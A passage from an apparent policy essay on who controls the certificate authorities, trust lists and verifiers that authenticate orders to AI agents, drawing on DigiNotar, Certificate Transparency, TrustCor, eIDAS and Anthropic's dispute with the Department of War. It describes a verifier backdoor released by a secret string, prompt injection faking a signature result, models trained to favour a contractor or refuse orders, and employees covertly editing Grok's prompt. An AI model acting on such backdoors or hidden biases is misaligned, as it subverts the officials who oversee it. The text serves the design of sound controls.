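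Issuing a certificate should also require two people, with hardware that enforces the rule. DigiNotar did have a rule of this kind. Two people approved each request, the software marked it as approved in a database, and an employee passed it to a CA server, which signed automatically. The HSM never checked for the approvals, so the intruder could skip them. A stronger design gives each approver a separate key. Write c for the full contents of the proposed certificate, and a₁ and a₂ for the two approvers' signatures on it. The HSM signs c only if:

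Verify(pk₁, c, a₁) = accept and Verify(pk₂, c, a₂) = accept

Someone who controls the CA server can then submit requests but cannot approve them. The approvers must see the contents on a device that the server does not control, or the intruder can show them one certificate and have them sign another. An AI reviewer would be a poor replacement for either person, because the AI judge in Sambrook and Sovio's trials approved every substitute document with a plausible file name. Commercial web CAs issue too many certificates for two people to inspect each one, but a ministry that appoints a few hundred authorised officials a year could easily do so.

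Two approvers do not help if one minister can dismiss both, so each CA also needs limits on what it may certify. According to *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), a warning from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, hundreds of companies then issued website certificates under limited supervision. Browsers would generally accept a certificate from any of these companies for any website, which is why a Dutch company's servers could produce 25 certificates for the CIA. The certificate standard allows a parent CA to list the names that a subordinate may certify, and a verifier that enforces the list rejects the subordinate's certificates for any other name.

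Suppose that twenty government agencies each run a CA, and that each has an independent 1% chance of capture in a year. If the verifier accepts any of them for any office, the chance that somebody can forge the finance ministry's orders is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If only the finance CA can certify finance officials, the chance that a captor can impersonate them falls to 1%. The chance that at least one agency loses its CA remains 18%, but the captor can then impersonate only that agency's officials. In 2011, Chrome similarly limited which CAs could certify Google's own websites, and this check produced the warning that exposed the attack.

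The remaining control is a log that the CA's administrators cannot change. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend a separate logging server behind a one-way gateway, which lets records in but prevents anyone on the CA's network from editing them. The log should hold the whole certificate, so that a copy with a new public key can be detected. Someone outside the CA should compare the log with the approvals every day and receive an alarm if the comparison fails to run. DigiNotar lost nine days because its comparison had stopped.

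### How Certificate Transparency works

With an internal log, outsiders still depend on the CA to report what it finds. The web's main response to DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that outside organisations run. A CA can still issue a false certificate, but the certificate is hard to use without also publishing it. The usual process has five steps.

1. The CA prepares a certificate and sends a preliminary version to several logs.
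2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set period, typically 24 hours. The CA includes these timestamps in the final certificate.
3. The log adds the entry to a list that anyone can read.
4. A browser that receives the certificate checks the CA's signature and the timestamps. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
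5. Website owners, or monitoring services acting for them, search the new entries for certificates that they did not request.

The log's structure makes later tampering detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. The log computes a fingerprint for each entry, then joins neighbouring fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair:

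h = H(h_left, h_right)

The log repeats this until a single value, the root hash, remains, and signs that value. Changing or deleting any old entry would change the root hash. To prove that a certificate is among n entries, the log supplies about log₂ n fingerprints, from which the reader can recompute the root hash. For a billion certificates, that means 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's list contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

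A dishonest log operator could still show one list to the ministry and another to everyone else. Each list would look consistent to its readers, so monitors must compare the root hashes they have received. A state that ran every log and monitor through one agency would lose this protection.

If such checks had been in place in 2011, DigiNotar's silence about the intrusion would have mattered much less. If the intruder had submitted the false Google certificate to the logs, Google could have found it within about a day. Otherwise, the certificate would have lacked the logs' timestamps, and browsers that required them would have rejected it.

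### The Fina certificates

A recent case tested whether anyone reads the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare, an internet company, uses that address for a public service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a security blog, explains that an attacker who held such a certificate and could also reroute traffic could intercept users' requests before any protected connection formed.

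Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a full timeline. Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It revoked four others within minutes. The remaining seven stayed valid for between nine and 102 days. The evidence was in public logs throughout, but nobody raised a public alarm until 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued.

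Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates because it helps run the logs and sells a monitoring service that alerts customers to false ones. But its system did not send alerts for certificates that named a numerical address, and it had not switched on monitoring for all of its own names, which produced too many alerts to review. Its staff then misjudged two private reports. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) listed the certificates in *Incident Report*, a message to a public mailing list, and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare's team saw the message and began to investigate.

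Cloudflare then alerted Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default. Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours later, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning. Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla had never included Fina in their root stores, so their users faced no risk under default settings.

Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It also told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it could not rule out interception on a user's own network. The certificates were discovered partly by luck, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not require public logging. A malicious issuer could have left them out of the logs and still had them accepted.

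The delays in the two cases show how slowly people can react even when the evidence exists.

| Event | DigiNotar | Fina CA |
|---|---|---|
| First false certificate | 10 July 2011 | 18 February 2024 |
| First public warning | 28 August 2011, after 49 days | 1 September 2025, after 561 days |
| Revocation of all known false certificates | 1 September 2011, after 53 days | 4 September 2025, after 564 days |

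A government could do better than Cloudflare because it has far fewer certificates to watch. The finance ministry should know in advance about every new certificate in its name, so software can flag any log entry that does not match an approved appointment. The audit office or a parliamentary committee should receive the same alert, in case the person who ordered the false certificate also supervises the ministry's staff. Where publishing officials' names would endanger them, the logs could be open only to several such bodies. That would protect the officials but leave fewer people who might notice what the official monitors miss.

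### When an AI acts before anyone reads the log

Late detection still helped on the web because the attacker needed to keep using the same certificate. The number of Iranian victims was still rising when DigiNotar revoked it, so revocation spared others, though it couldn't protect email the attacker might already have read. An attacker who controls an AI agent might need only one forged order to empty an account or fire a weapon within seconds, and would then have no further use for the certificate.

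The usual rules for public logs are too slow for this. Suppose a captor certifies a false finance official at noon and submits a payment order one second later. A verifier that accepts the log's signed promise to publish the entry will release the payment immediately. The log may have until noon the next day to publish it, so nobody outside the CA would have had a chance to object before the payment was released.

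A verifier for high-stakes orders should therefore demand proof of publication, and should also refuse any certificate that has been public for less than a waiting period W. The ministry can choose W by adding up the time it needs to notice a false certificate, decide to revoke it, and deliver the revocation to every verifier:

W > t_notice + t_decide + t_deliver

If these take one, two and twelve hours, W must exceed fifteen hours. A ministry whose monitoring desk closes at weekends would need a wait of several days. The wait applies only to new certificates, so an official whose certificate is already old enough can still give an urgent order at once. But it delays a new minister's first order, and it would block an official who had to replace a lost key during a crisis. The ministry could prepare spare certificates, but it would have to guard their private keys as carefully as those in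 use.

The waiting period does not stop a thief who uses an official's established key. It also fails if the captor controls revocation as well as issuance, because even if the ministry spotted the false certificate on the first day, it could not stop the verifier from accepting it when the period ended.

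## Deciding which authorities to trust

If a captor controls both issuance and revocation at a CA, the ministry can still remove that CA's trust anchor from the verifier. But a captor who controls the root store can add a friendly CA or remove one that an honest office depends on, without breaking into either CA.

Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft make most of the decisions about which certificate authorities (CAs) to trust on the web, because their root stores determine which certificates the main browsers and operating systems accept. A CA that wants to join a root store submits audit reports and answers questions. Mozilla conducts this questioning on a public mailing list. Firefox's approval takes at least two years, according to IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022). Mozilla's policy is to weigh the risk to typical users, and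 it reserves the right to refuse or remove any CA without explanation.

In *Certified Lies* (2010), Soghoian and Stamm counted 264 root CAs that Microsoft trusted, 166 that Apple trusted and 144 that Firefox trusted. Microsoft's list included CAs belonging to 22 governments, among them those of Tunisia, Turkey, the United States and Uruguay. Windows users could not easily see the full list, because a new copy of Windows displayed fewer than 15 of the 264 and silently downloaded the others when a website needed them.

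A list of roots also leaves out the subordinate CAs that the roots have certified. Kathleen Wilson, who worked on Mozilla's root programme, wrote in 2019 that more than 3,000 subordinate CA certificates depended on the roots the programme had admitted. In most cases the root CA kept the private keys and checked the applicants itself, but some outside companies ran their own subordinate CAs. A ministry that approves ten trust anchors may therefore have approved many more than ten organisations, unless its verifier rejects subordinates the ministry has not listed.

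### When a state compels a certificate authority

Soghoian and Stamm argued that a state can order a certificate authority (CA) to cooperate instead of breaking into it. Governments already compel telephone and email companies to help with surveillance. In their "compelled certificate creation attack", an agency obtains a court order requiring the CA to issue a certificate for someone else's website without its usual identity check. The agency could also demand a subordinate CA certificate, then produce as many false certificates as it liked without the CA's further help or knowledge.

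They had no direct evidence that any state had done this. Their best indirect evidence was a brochure from Packet Forensics, an Arizona company that sold a small interception device to governments. In the brochure, the company told customers they could load the device with a genuine key, possibly obtained by court order, or generate a lookalike. A spokesman denied to a journalist that the product worked as advertised. The next day he said that its technology was nothing special and that its market was law enforcement.

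A government that runs its own CA might still prefer to compel a private company, because a false certificate signed by the state CA would prove the state's involvement to anyone who found a copy. But Soghoian and Stamm doubted that American surveillance statutes allowed such an order, since the court would be making a CA lie about the one thing it exists to confirm. One CA told them it had built a "kill switch" to erase its data and move elsewhere if it received a court order. If officials' certificates depended on that CA, using the switch could stop a ministry's genuine orders.

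Soghoian and Stamm were less worried about a state spying on its own residents' dealings with a local bank, because it could order the bank to hand over the records. That reasoning does not apply to AI agents, because an intelligence service with no authority to move the finance ministry's money might still be able to compel the CA that certifies finance officials. Keeping foreign CAs off the list would not prevent this, since the threat comes from within the same government. If the two approvers of each certificate work for different institutions, such as the ministry and the audit office, the service would have to compel both.

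Soghoian and Stamm also built a browser extension, CertLock, that recorded the country of the CA that had certified each website and warned the user if the country changed. It could not detect a false certificate that a state had compelled from a CA in the same country as the original CA. An AI's verifier could apply a stricter check by recording the exact CA for each office and holding any order certified by a different one until a human confirmed the change. This would catch a false certificate from any other CA, but not one from the office's usual CA.

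### DarkMatter and TrustCor

Two companies lost the browsers' trust because of alleged links to surveillance, although nobody had shown that either had issued a false certificate.

DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, asked Mozilla in December 2017 to admit four trust anchors, two of which carried the country's name. Browsers already accepted its certificates because QuoVadis, an established CA, had made it a subordinate CA. *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019) opened a public debate about whether to remove that status as well as refuse the application. Reuters had recently reported, citing former staff and internal documents, that the company ran a hacking operation for the Emirati government whose targets included Americans and the wife of a jailed critic.

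DarkMatter called the allegations baseless. It pointed out that it had passed two independent audits, published its website certificates in public logs and ran its CA as a separate business. Thayer acknowledged that Mozilla had no direct evidence of misused certificates. But one man owned both businesses, and Thayer did not believe changing the companies' names or legal structure would make them independent. In July 2019 he recommended that Mozilla refuse the application and distrust the company's existing certificates, and Wilson agreed.

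DarkMatter appealed, and a committee of Mozilla's technical leaders rejected the appeal in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, which Rescorla (2020) published on its behalf. DarkMatter had complained that most of Mozilla's revenue came from search companies that also ran root stores and had an interest in the CA market. The committee thought this link tenuous. It called audits "a floor, not a ceiling". To a complaint of discrimination, it replied that the policy protects users, not a state's wish to run its own trust anchor. Emirati websites could still get certificates from other CAs, and DarkMatter could work under an established CA that kept the keys and checked the applicants.

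The committee asked only whether Thayer's judgment had been reasonable. It deferred to him on the facts and declined to consider a complaint under competition law. As a result, no outside tribunal tested the allegations or the company's defence.

The TrustCor case began on 8 November 2022, when Reardon (2022) posted *concerns about Trustcor* to Mozilla's mailing list. TrustCor was a CA that the main browsers already trusted. Reardon had studied Measurement Systems, a Panamanian company whose code secretly collected data from phone users. Schneier (2022), in *An Untrustworthy TLS Certificate in Browsers*, quoted the Washington Post's finding that TrustCor had the same officers, agents and partners as Measurement Systems. The newspaper also identified Measurement Systems as an affiliate of Packet Forensics, the company whose brochure Soghoian and Stamm had found twelve years earlier.

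Mozilla (2022) gave TrustCor two weeks to explain its ownership and how spyware had got into a test version of MsgSafe, its encrypted email app. Google added that TrustCor was its auditor's only client among publicly trusted certificate authorities. The auditor's report described operations in Toronto, while TrustCor's own documents put its data centres in Phoenix.

TrustCor denied having any business relationship with Measurement Systems or Packet Forensics, or sharing officers or owners with either. It said that the two Panamanian companies had once shared a group of investment funds, which had dissolved in 2021, and that an agreement barred investors from its CA operations. According to TrustCor, developers had added the code to a test app that it never released as a finished product.

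According to Mozilla's decision, nobody disputed that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared officers until at least 2021, or that a developer hired by TrustCor had access to the readable source code of the spyware. Mozilla treated ownership by Packet Forensics as uncertain. Neither Mozilla nor Google, which had done its own review, found evidence of false certificates. Mozilla still concluded that the risk outweighed the benefit to users, partly because TrustCor had based its case for membership on MsgSafe, which sent messages to the company's servers unencrypted despite advertising the opposite.

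Firefox stopped accepting new TrustCor certificates from 30 November, 22 days after Reardon's message. Microsoft set its cut-off at 1 November, TechSpot reported. Certificates issued before the cut-off remained valid until they expired, so that websites had time to switch. TrustCor could therefore have backdated new certificates, and Mozilla warned that it would remove the roots at once if that happened. Backdating would not work against a verifier that counts a certificate's age from its publication in an independent log.

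### Whether ties alone justify exclusion

Wilson defended the DarkMatter decision by comparing Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who has no effective recourse if the borrower defaults. She regretted an earlier decision to admit CNNIC, a Chinese CA, despite concerns raised during its application. Someone later used false certificates issued under a CNNIC root to intercept traffic. If Mozilla had to prove misuse before rejecting a CA, it would have had to admit CNNIC, and it could act only after users had been harmed.

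The opposite worry is that CAs are held to different standards. DarkMatter argued that Mozilla had invented a new standard for it because of where it was based. Soghoian and Stamm's argument lends this some support, because every CA, including the American ones, operates under a government that might compel it. Browsers can't reject CAs for that reason alone, or they would have none left to trust. The evidence against DarkMatter and TrustCor was more specific, since it concerned people who controlled a CA and also owned or ran a company accused of surveillance.

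A decision to exclude a CA does not need the standard of proof of a criminal trial. Let p be the yearly chance that the CA will certify a captor, L the loss if it does, and B the yearly benefit of keeping it on the list. Excluding it is worthwhile when:

p × L > B

Suppose an impostor certified as a finance official could cost the ministry €500 million, and admitting one more CA would save €1 million a year in administration. The ministry should then refuse the CA if the risk of it certifying such an impostor exceeds 0.2% a year. No investigation could reliably distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, so the ministry has to rely on indirect evidence, such as who owns the CA.

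The benefit B is small only when another CA can do the same job. If the accused CA is the only one that certifies parliament's officials, removing it on suspicion would stop parliament from commanding its own agents, and a hostile executive could cause this with a plausible allegation. Ties should therefore be enough to refuse a new CA, but they should be enough to remove an established one only once a replacement is ready for every office that depends on it. If there is evidence that the CA has issued false certificates, the ministry should suspend it immediately and accept the interruption.

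### Kazakhstan's state root

Kazakhstan tried to add a trust anchor without the browser makers' consent. In July 2019, internet providers there told customers to install a government root certificate on their devices. The state could then decrypt traffic to sites such as Facebook and Google without triggering a browser warning. Mozilla had already declined a request to include a Kazakh government root. In August, Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject the certificate even if a user had installed it, and blocked a second attempt in December 2020.

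The browser makers protected people who had little real choice about installing the certificate, and they did it by overriding a government and the settings on millions of privately owned devices. A foreign company that writes a ministry's verifier would have the same power over the ministry's trust anchor, and the ministry might not find out until its officials' orders stopped working.

### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

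The European Union tried to limit the browser makers' discretion by law. Its eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and signatures, provides for qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which name the person or company behind a website. National supervisors approve the companies that issue QWACs and add those companies to national trusted lists. A revision adopted in April 2024 obliges browsers to recognise QWACs and display the website owner's identity.

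In total, 504 researchers from 39 countries signed the *Joint statement of scientists and NGOs on the EU’s proposed eIDAS reform* (2023) when the reform's text was near-final. They argued that any member state could, on its own, designate keys that every browser in the EU would have to trust, and then intercept any EU citizen's traffic. They also warned that browsers could not permanently withdraw that trust without the same state's approval, and they expected other governments to demand the same power. They objected to a clause barring browsers from imposing extra requirements on qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), because browsers improve their checks as attacks change.

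Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) raised a similar objection about security checks. The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) objected that the law moved the choice of whom to trust from browsers to governments.

On the other side, European Signature Dialog (2023), an industry group, complained that browsers' decisions had "no recourse or oversight". The complaint had some substance, since Mozilla's own staff decided DarkMatter's appeal. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a campaign against the article, replied that the group's members had a financial interest in selling QWACs. It added that the group itself had said browsers would need permission from ETSI, a European standards body, before applying checks such as Certificate Transparency.

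In its reply, annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission interpreted the duty to recognise QWACs as covering only the display of the website owner's identity. On this reading, browsers would keep their own security policies, including how they encrypt connections and authenticate the keys for them.

The final European Union law gives each side part of what it wanted. A recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, states that browser makers remain free to secure web traffic as they think best. The articles are stricter. They keep the ban on extra mandatory requirements, and Article 45a lets a browser maker act against a QWAC only when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity in identified certificates. The browser maker must notify the Commission and the national supervisor.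 If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end its measures.

Under that test, a browser would have struggled to justify the action against TrustCor, because Mozilla had found troubling ownership but no breach or false certificate. A supervisor in the CA's own country would also have made the final decision. If an AI's trust list followed the same rule, a government that had captured its national CA could keep the CA on the list by controlling the supervisor.

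The technical rules have since removed much of the immediate danger. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) chose an ETSI standard for QWACs in browsers and restated that browsers are free to make their own security decisions. Under the standard, a website can either use a single certificate for both identity and encryption, or secure the connection with an ordinary certificate and supply a QWAC separately. Code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, supports the second approach, which lets the browser still choose which CAs may secure a connection, while the national lists determine whose statement of identity it displays. Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* notes that using separate certificates takes much more work for browsers and website operators than using a single one.

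Mozilla announced in its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) that Firefox would support QWACs from version 153, and the Commission's rules apply from 6 January 2027. Nobody has yet used the law to force a surveillance CA into a browser. But the articles remain, and the Commission can replace the standard more easily than the EU can amend the law. Bitkom, the German digital trade association, asked in its position paper *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025) that QWAC issuers not have to join browsers' root programmes, though it also supported public logging once Europe has its own logs.

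Separating identity from encryption would be useful for AI. A ministry may need to recognise certificates from many foreign or private CAs, for instance to confirm who sent it an invoice. It should keep those CAs on one list, and keep a separate, much shorter list of CAs that can certify the people who command its AI agents. A treaty or law that required the ministry to recognise a foreign CA's certificates would then give that CA no power over the agents.

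### The end of US stewardship in 2016

A state can also give up control of a root. Until 2016 the US Commerce Department had to approve changes to the root zone, the file that tells computers where to find each top-level domain, such as .com or .nl. ICANN, a non-profit in California, processed the requests under a contract with the department, and the company Verisign edited the file. Officials described the approval as largely procedural, but other governments disliked that one country had this power.

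In March 2014 the department announced that it would hand over this role, but would not accept a plan that gave it to another government or an intergovernmental body. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments spent about two years agreeing on a replacement. They gave ICANN's member communities the power to reject its budget and remove its directors, so that the board would still be accountable. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

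The transfer removed one government's formal veto, but ICANN is still a California organisation under American law, and a court there can give it orders. The transfer also took two and a half years, in peacetime, with a government that wanted to give up control. Designers of an AI's trust list should settle who will control it before the system is in use, because a later government may not be willing to give up control.

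### Rules for an AI's trust list

An AI's trust list should be far shorter than a browser's, because a ministry knows which offices may command its agents. These conditions for admission follow from the cases above:

- The list names the offices that the CA may certify.
- The CA discloses everyone who can appoint its managers, buy it or legally compel it, and must apply again if its ownership changes.
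- The CA keeps all private keys itself and does not create subordinates without a separate application.
- The body that controls the list chooses and pays the auditor.
- The decision and the reasons for it are public, with an appeal to people who did not make it.

These conditions leave open who should decide.

| Decider | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's vendor | Acts quickly and has the technical skill | Answers to its own owners and courts, and may compete with the CAs it judges |
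| State that uses the AI | Answers to voters and courts at home | Judges CAs that it runs or depends on, and may protect a captured one |
| Multi-party body | No single member can admit an ally | Moves slowly, and loses its independence if one person fills the seats |

If the vendor alone signs the verifier's updates, letting it choose the trusted authorities gives it no new power, because it can already forge or block any order. Giving the executive control of the list instead would add a second party able to capture the system without weakening the vendor. A multi-party body helps only if the ministry has also split control of the updates.

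For a high-stakes agent, the best choice is probably a multi-party body whose members come from separate institutions, with different thresholds for adding and removing CAs. Adding a hostile CA makes forgery possible, so a five-member body might require four votes to add any CA. Removing a CA makes forgery harder but can block genuine orders, so three votes could be enough as long as every office keeps another working CA. Two members should be able to suspend a CA for a few days when they suspect false certificates, because a full vote may take longer than an attacker needs. The body should treat a second suspension for the same reason as a removal, which requires three votes. Otherwise, two members could block an office's orders indefinitely by renewing the suspension.

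Each member should sign the vote with their own key, and the verifier should check the signatures before it changes its list. Otherwise, the vendor or the host's administrator would still make the change, and could make one the members didn't vote for.

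## Establishing who controls the verifier

A rule that the verifier must check each member's signed vote before the trust list changes helps only if the verifier follows it. Whoever wrote the verifier could have made it ignore the votes.

### Why the author outranks the key holders

A signature moves no money by itself. A payment goes out because the verifier releases it, and the finance ministry believes it has bought a verifier with this rule:

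release m if Verify(pk, m, σ) = accept

The author could have supplied a slightly different one:

release m if Verify(pk, m, σ) = accept, or if m contains t

Here t is a string that only the author knows. Anyone who has t can put it in the payment reference and send an order without a signature.

The key holders would not notice in ordinary use, because the two rules give the same answer for every order that lacks t. They could not find t by guessing either. If t has 128 random bits, trying every possible string at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

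The key holders also could not use their keys to overrule the author. They can revoke a certificate, replace a trust anchor or raise the threshold from three signatures to four, but these changes take effect only if the verifier applies them. An order that contains t passes without any certificate, so there is nothing to revoke. The author can block orders just as easily, for instance by programming the verifier to reject one office's signatures after a chosen date.

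The holders regain some power if a lower layer decides which verifier may run. If the computer's chip starts only programs that three of the five holders have signed, the holders could replace a dishonest verifier once they discovered it. But the chip's designer could also have built in an exception, so the ministry now depends on the designer. This can still be an improvement, because a company that sells the same simple chip to millions of customers has less reason to betray one ministry, and would find it harder, than a contractor who writes software only for that ministry.

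The program's author has an advantage through influence over what the machine does, though a court may still punish misuse of that influence. The advantage is smaller if independent reviewers have checked the program and the author can no longer change it. Whether the author can still change it depends on who signs and delivers updates.

Even when the verifier is a separate program, the people who train the model can train it to refuse orders or to carry out a genuine order in a way the signer didn't intend. Suppose the minister signs an order to pay up to two million euros to firms repairing flood damage. The verifier confirms that each payment is within the limit and goes to a registered firm, but the model chooses the firms. A developer who had trained it to favour one company could redirect public money without forging anything. If the order named the account and the amount, the model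 would not have that choice.

### Weights, software or hardware

A developer could put the check in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, by training it to act only on validly signed orders. But a language model cannot reliably do the long arithmetic of a signature check unaided, so in practice it would call another program and read the result as text. An attacker who can insert text into the model's input could then falsely report that the signature is valid. The developer controls this kind of check, as does anyone who can retrain a copy or choose which weights the computer loads.

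The verifier is better placed in ordinary software around the model than in the model itself. Racioppi's checking program works this way. It always gives the same answer to the same input, and attackers cannot use persuasion to change that answer. A competent reviewer can read a short program of this kind in full. The program's author controls it, along with whoever signs its updates and whoever administers the machine it runs on.

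A separate device, like the chip in AULA's drone, protects the check from that administrator, but only if the action cannot happen without the device. The ministry could arrange for its bank to accept only payment instructions signed by the device, which would sign only after checking the minister's order. The bank would reject instructions from an agent that bypassed the device. This arrangement shifts control to the chip's designer, the factory, whoever signs the device's built-in software, and whoever physically holds the device.

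| Place of the check | Who can change it | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Developer, anyone who retrains a copy, whoever loads the weights | Behaviour on the cases tested |
| Surrounding software | Author, update signer, machine's administrator | Every line of the source, if the author supplies it |
| Separate hardware | Chip designer, factory, signer of built-in software, physical holder | Source of the built-in software, but little of the finished chip |

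For high-stakes orders, the best of these options is probably the separate device running a short, published program. The model then cannot release an invalid order, though it may still decline a valid one.

A ministry that can afford it could buy three devices from unrelated vendors and have the bank require signatures from any two. If each vendor has a 5% yearly chance of capture, independently of the others, the chance that a captor controls two or more is:

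3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ ≈ 0.7%

This is the chance of a forgery and also the chance of a block, compared with 5% for each with only one device. The bank's software now counts the signatures, so the bank is another party to examine.

Independence is hard to achieve even among honest programmers. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of one program and ran a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. Vendors who share a code library or an AI coding tool could also share a flaw or a back door.

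### How employees changed Grok's instructions

The software around a model also includes its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes far less work than retraining the model. According to Elon Musk's company xAI, its employees changed a system prompt without permission at least twice in 2025.

In February, users found that xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added them without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review,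 and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI said a software update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and that the fault was outside the language model. It did not call this change unauthorised. All three explanations come from the company, and no outside investigator has confirmed them.

If these accounts are accurate, a single employee was a minimal capturing group for the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users. xAI had a review process in May, and DigiNotar had a rule requiring two approvals, but both systems would carry out a change that had skipped those checks. Users caught the May change within hours because the replies were public and absurdly off topic. The public would not see the effects of a line in a payment agent's prompt that favoured one contractor. Publishing the prompt would help only if someone outside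 the company could confirm that the published text was the one in use.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

In 2026 an American appeals court had to consider how much control Anthropic keeps over its model Claude after delivering it to the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself. According to a March ruling in a parallel case, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through the contractor Palantir since November 2024. Since March 2025 the Department had also used Claude Gov, a version with different safeguards from the civilian one.

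Anthropic restricts what Claude does in three ways. It trains some limits into the model's weights, runs safeguards in the surrounding software that can detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, and sets other limits only by contract, in a usage policy that customers agree to.

In its contract dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept a term permitting all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

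The Department's reasons went beyond the contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

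Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told the court that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them, and that Anthropic could neither see nor control them afterwards. According to a later petition by the company, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the Department then changed its argument and objected that Anthropic could modify each new version before deployment.

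On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admitted encoding restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority replied to the point about the kill switch that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version. It added that the Department could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber".

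Anthropic and the majority can both be right, because they were describing different times. A developer that cannot reach a classified network has no power over the copy running there today. It still decides how the next version will behave, and the customer must either accept that version or stay with an ageing one. Testing lets the customer reject a version only for faults the testers find, and does not let the customer write a better one. The same holds for a verifier's vendor, so a promise that nobody has remote access only partly settles who controls the verifier.

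#### The dissent and the California ruling

The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The definition covers the danger that someone might sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, steal its data "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition depends on what the company does.

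Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, gives the same account of the dissent, with quotations, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

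Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary, wrongly reports that Henderson thought Anthropic fell within the definition, when she thought it did not. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that she did not reach the free speech claim because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorise the Department's action.

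A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California had set aside a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different statute with a narrower definition. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The D.C. Circuit said it had no quarrel with her conclusions under the narrower definition. But the two courts reached opposite results on free speech from much the same events. The D.C. majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Department had kept negotiating through years of the company's public advocacy.

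Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

The majority's approach is the useful one for listing minimal capturing groups, because a party that can make genuine orders fail belongs on the list whatever its motives. But Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions matters for what the designer does next. A ministry might even want some refusals, since a model that will not conduct mass surveillance is harder for a usurper to use, but it has to know about them before a crisis to plan around them. The contract should therefore list every restriction the developer has trained into the model and treat any undeclared one as a breach.

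Removing the developer's ability to refuse also gives more power to the official who demanded the change. The Department wanted to end a private company's veto over military operations, which is a reasonable aim for an elected government. But if someone later captured the Department, the same change would leave one fewer party able to stop them.

### How developers rank their own authority

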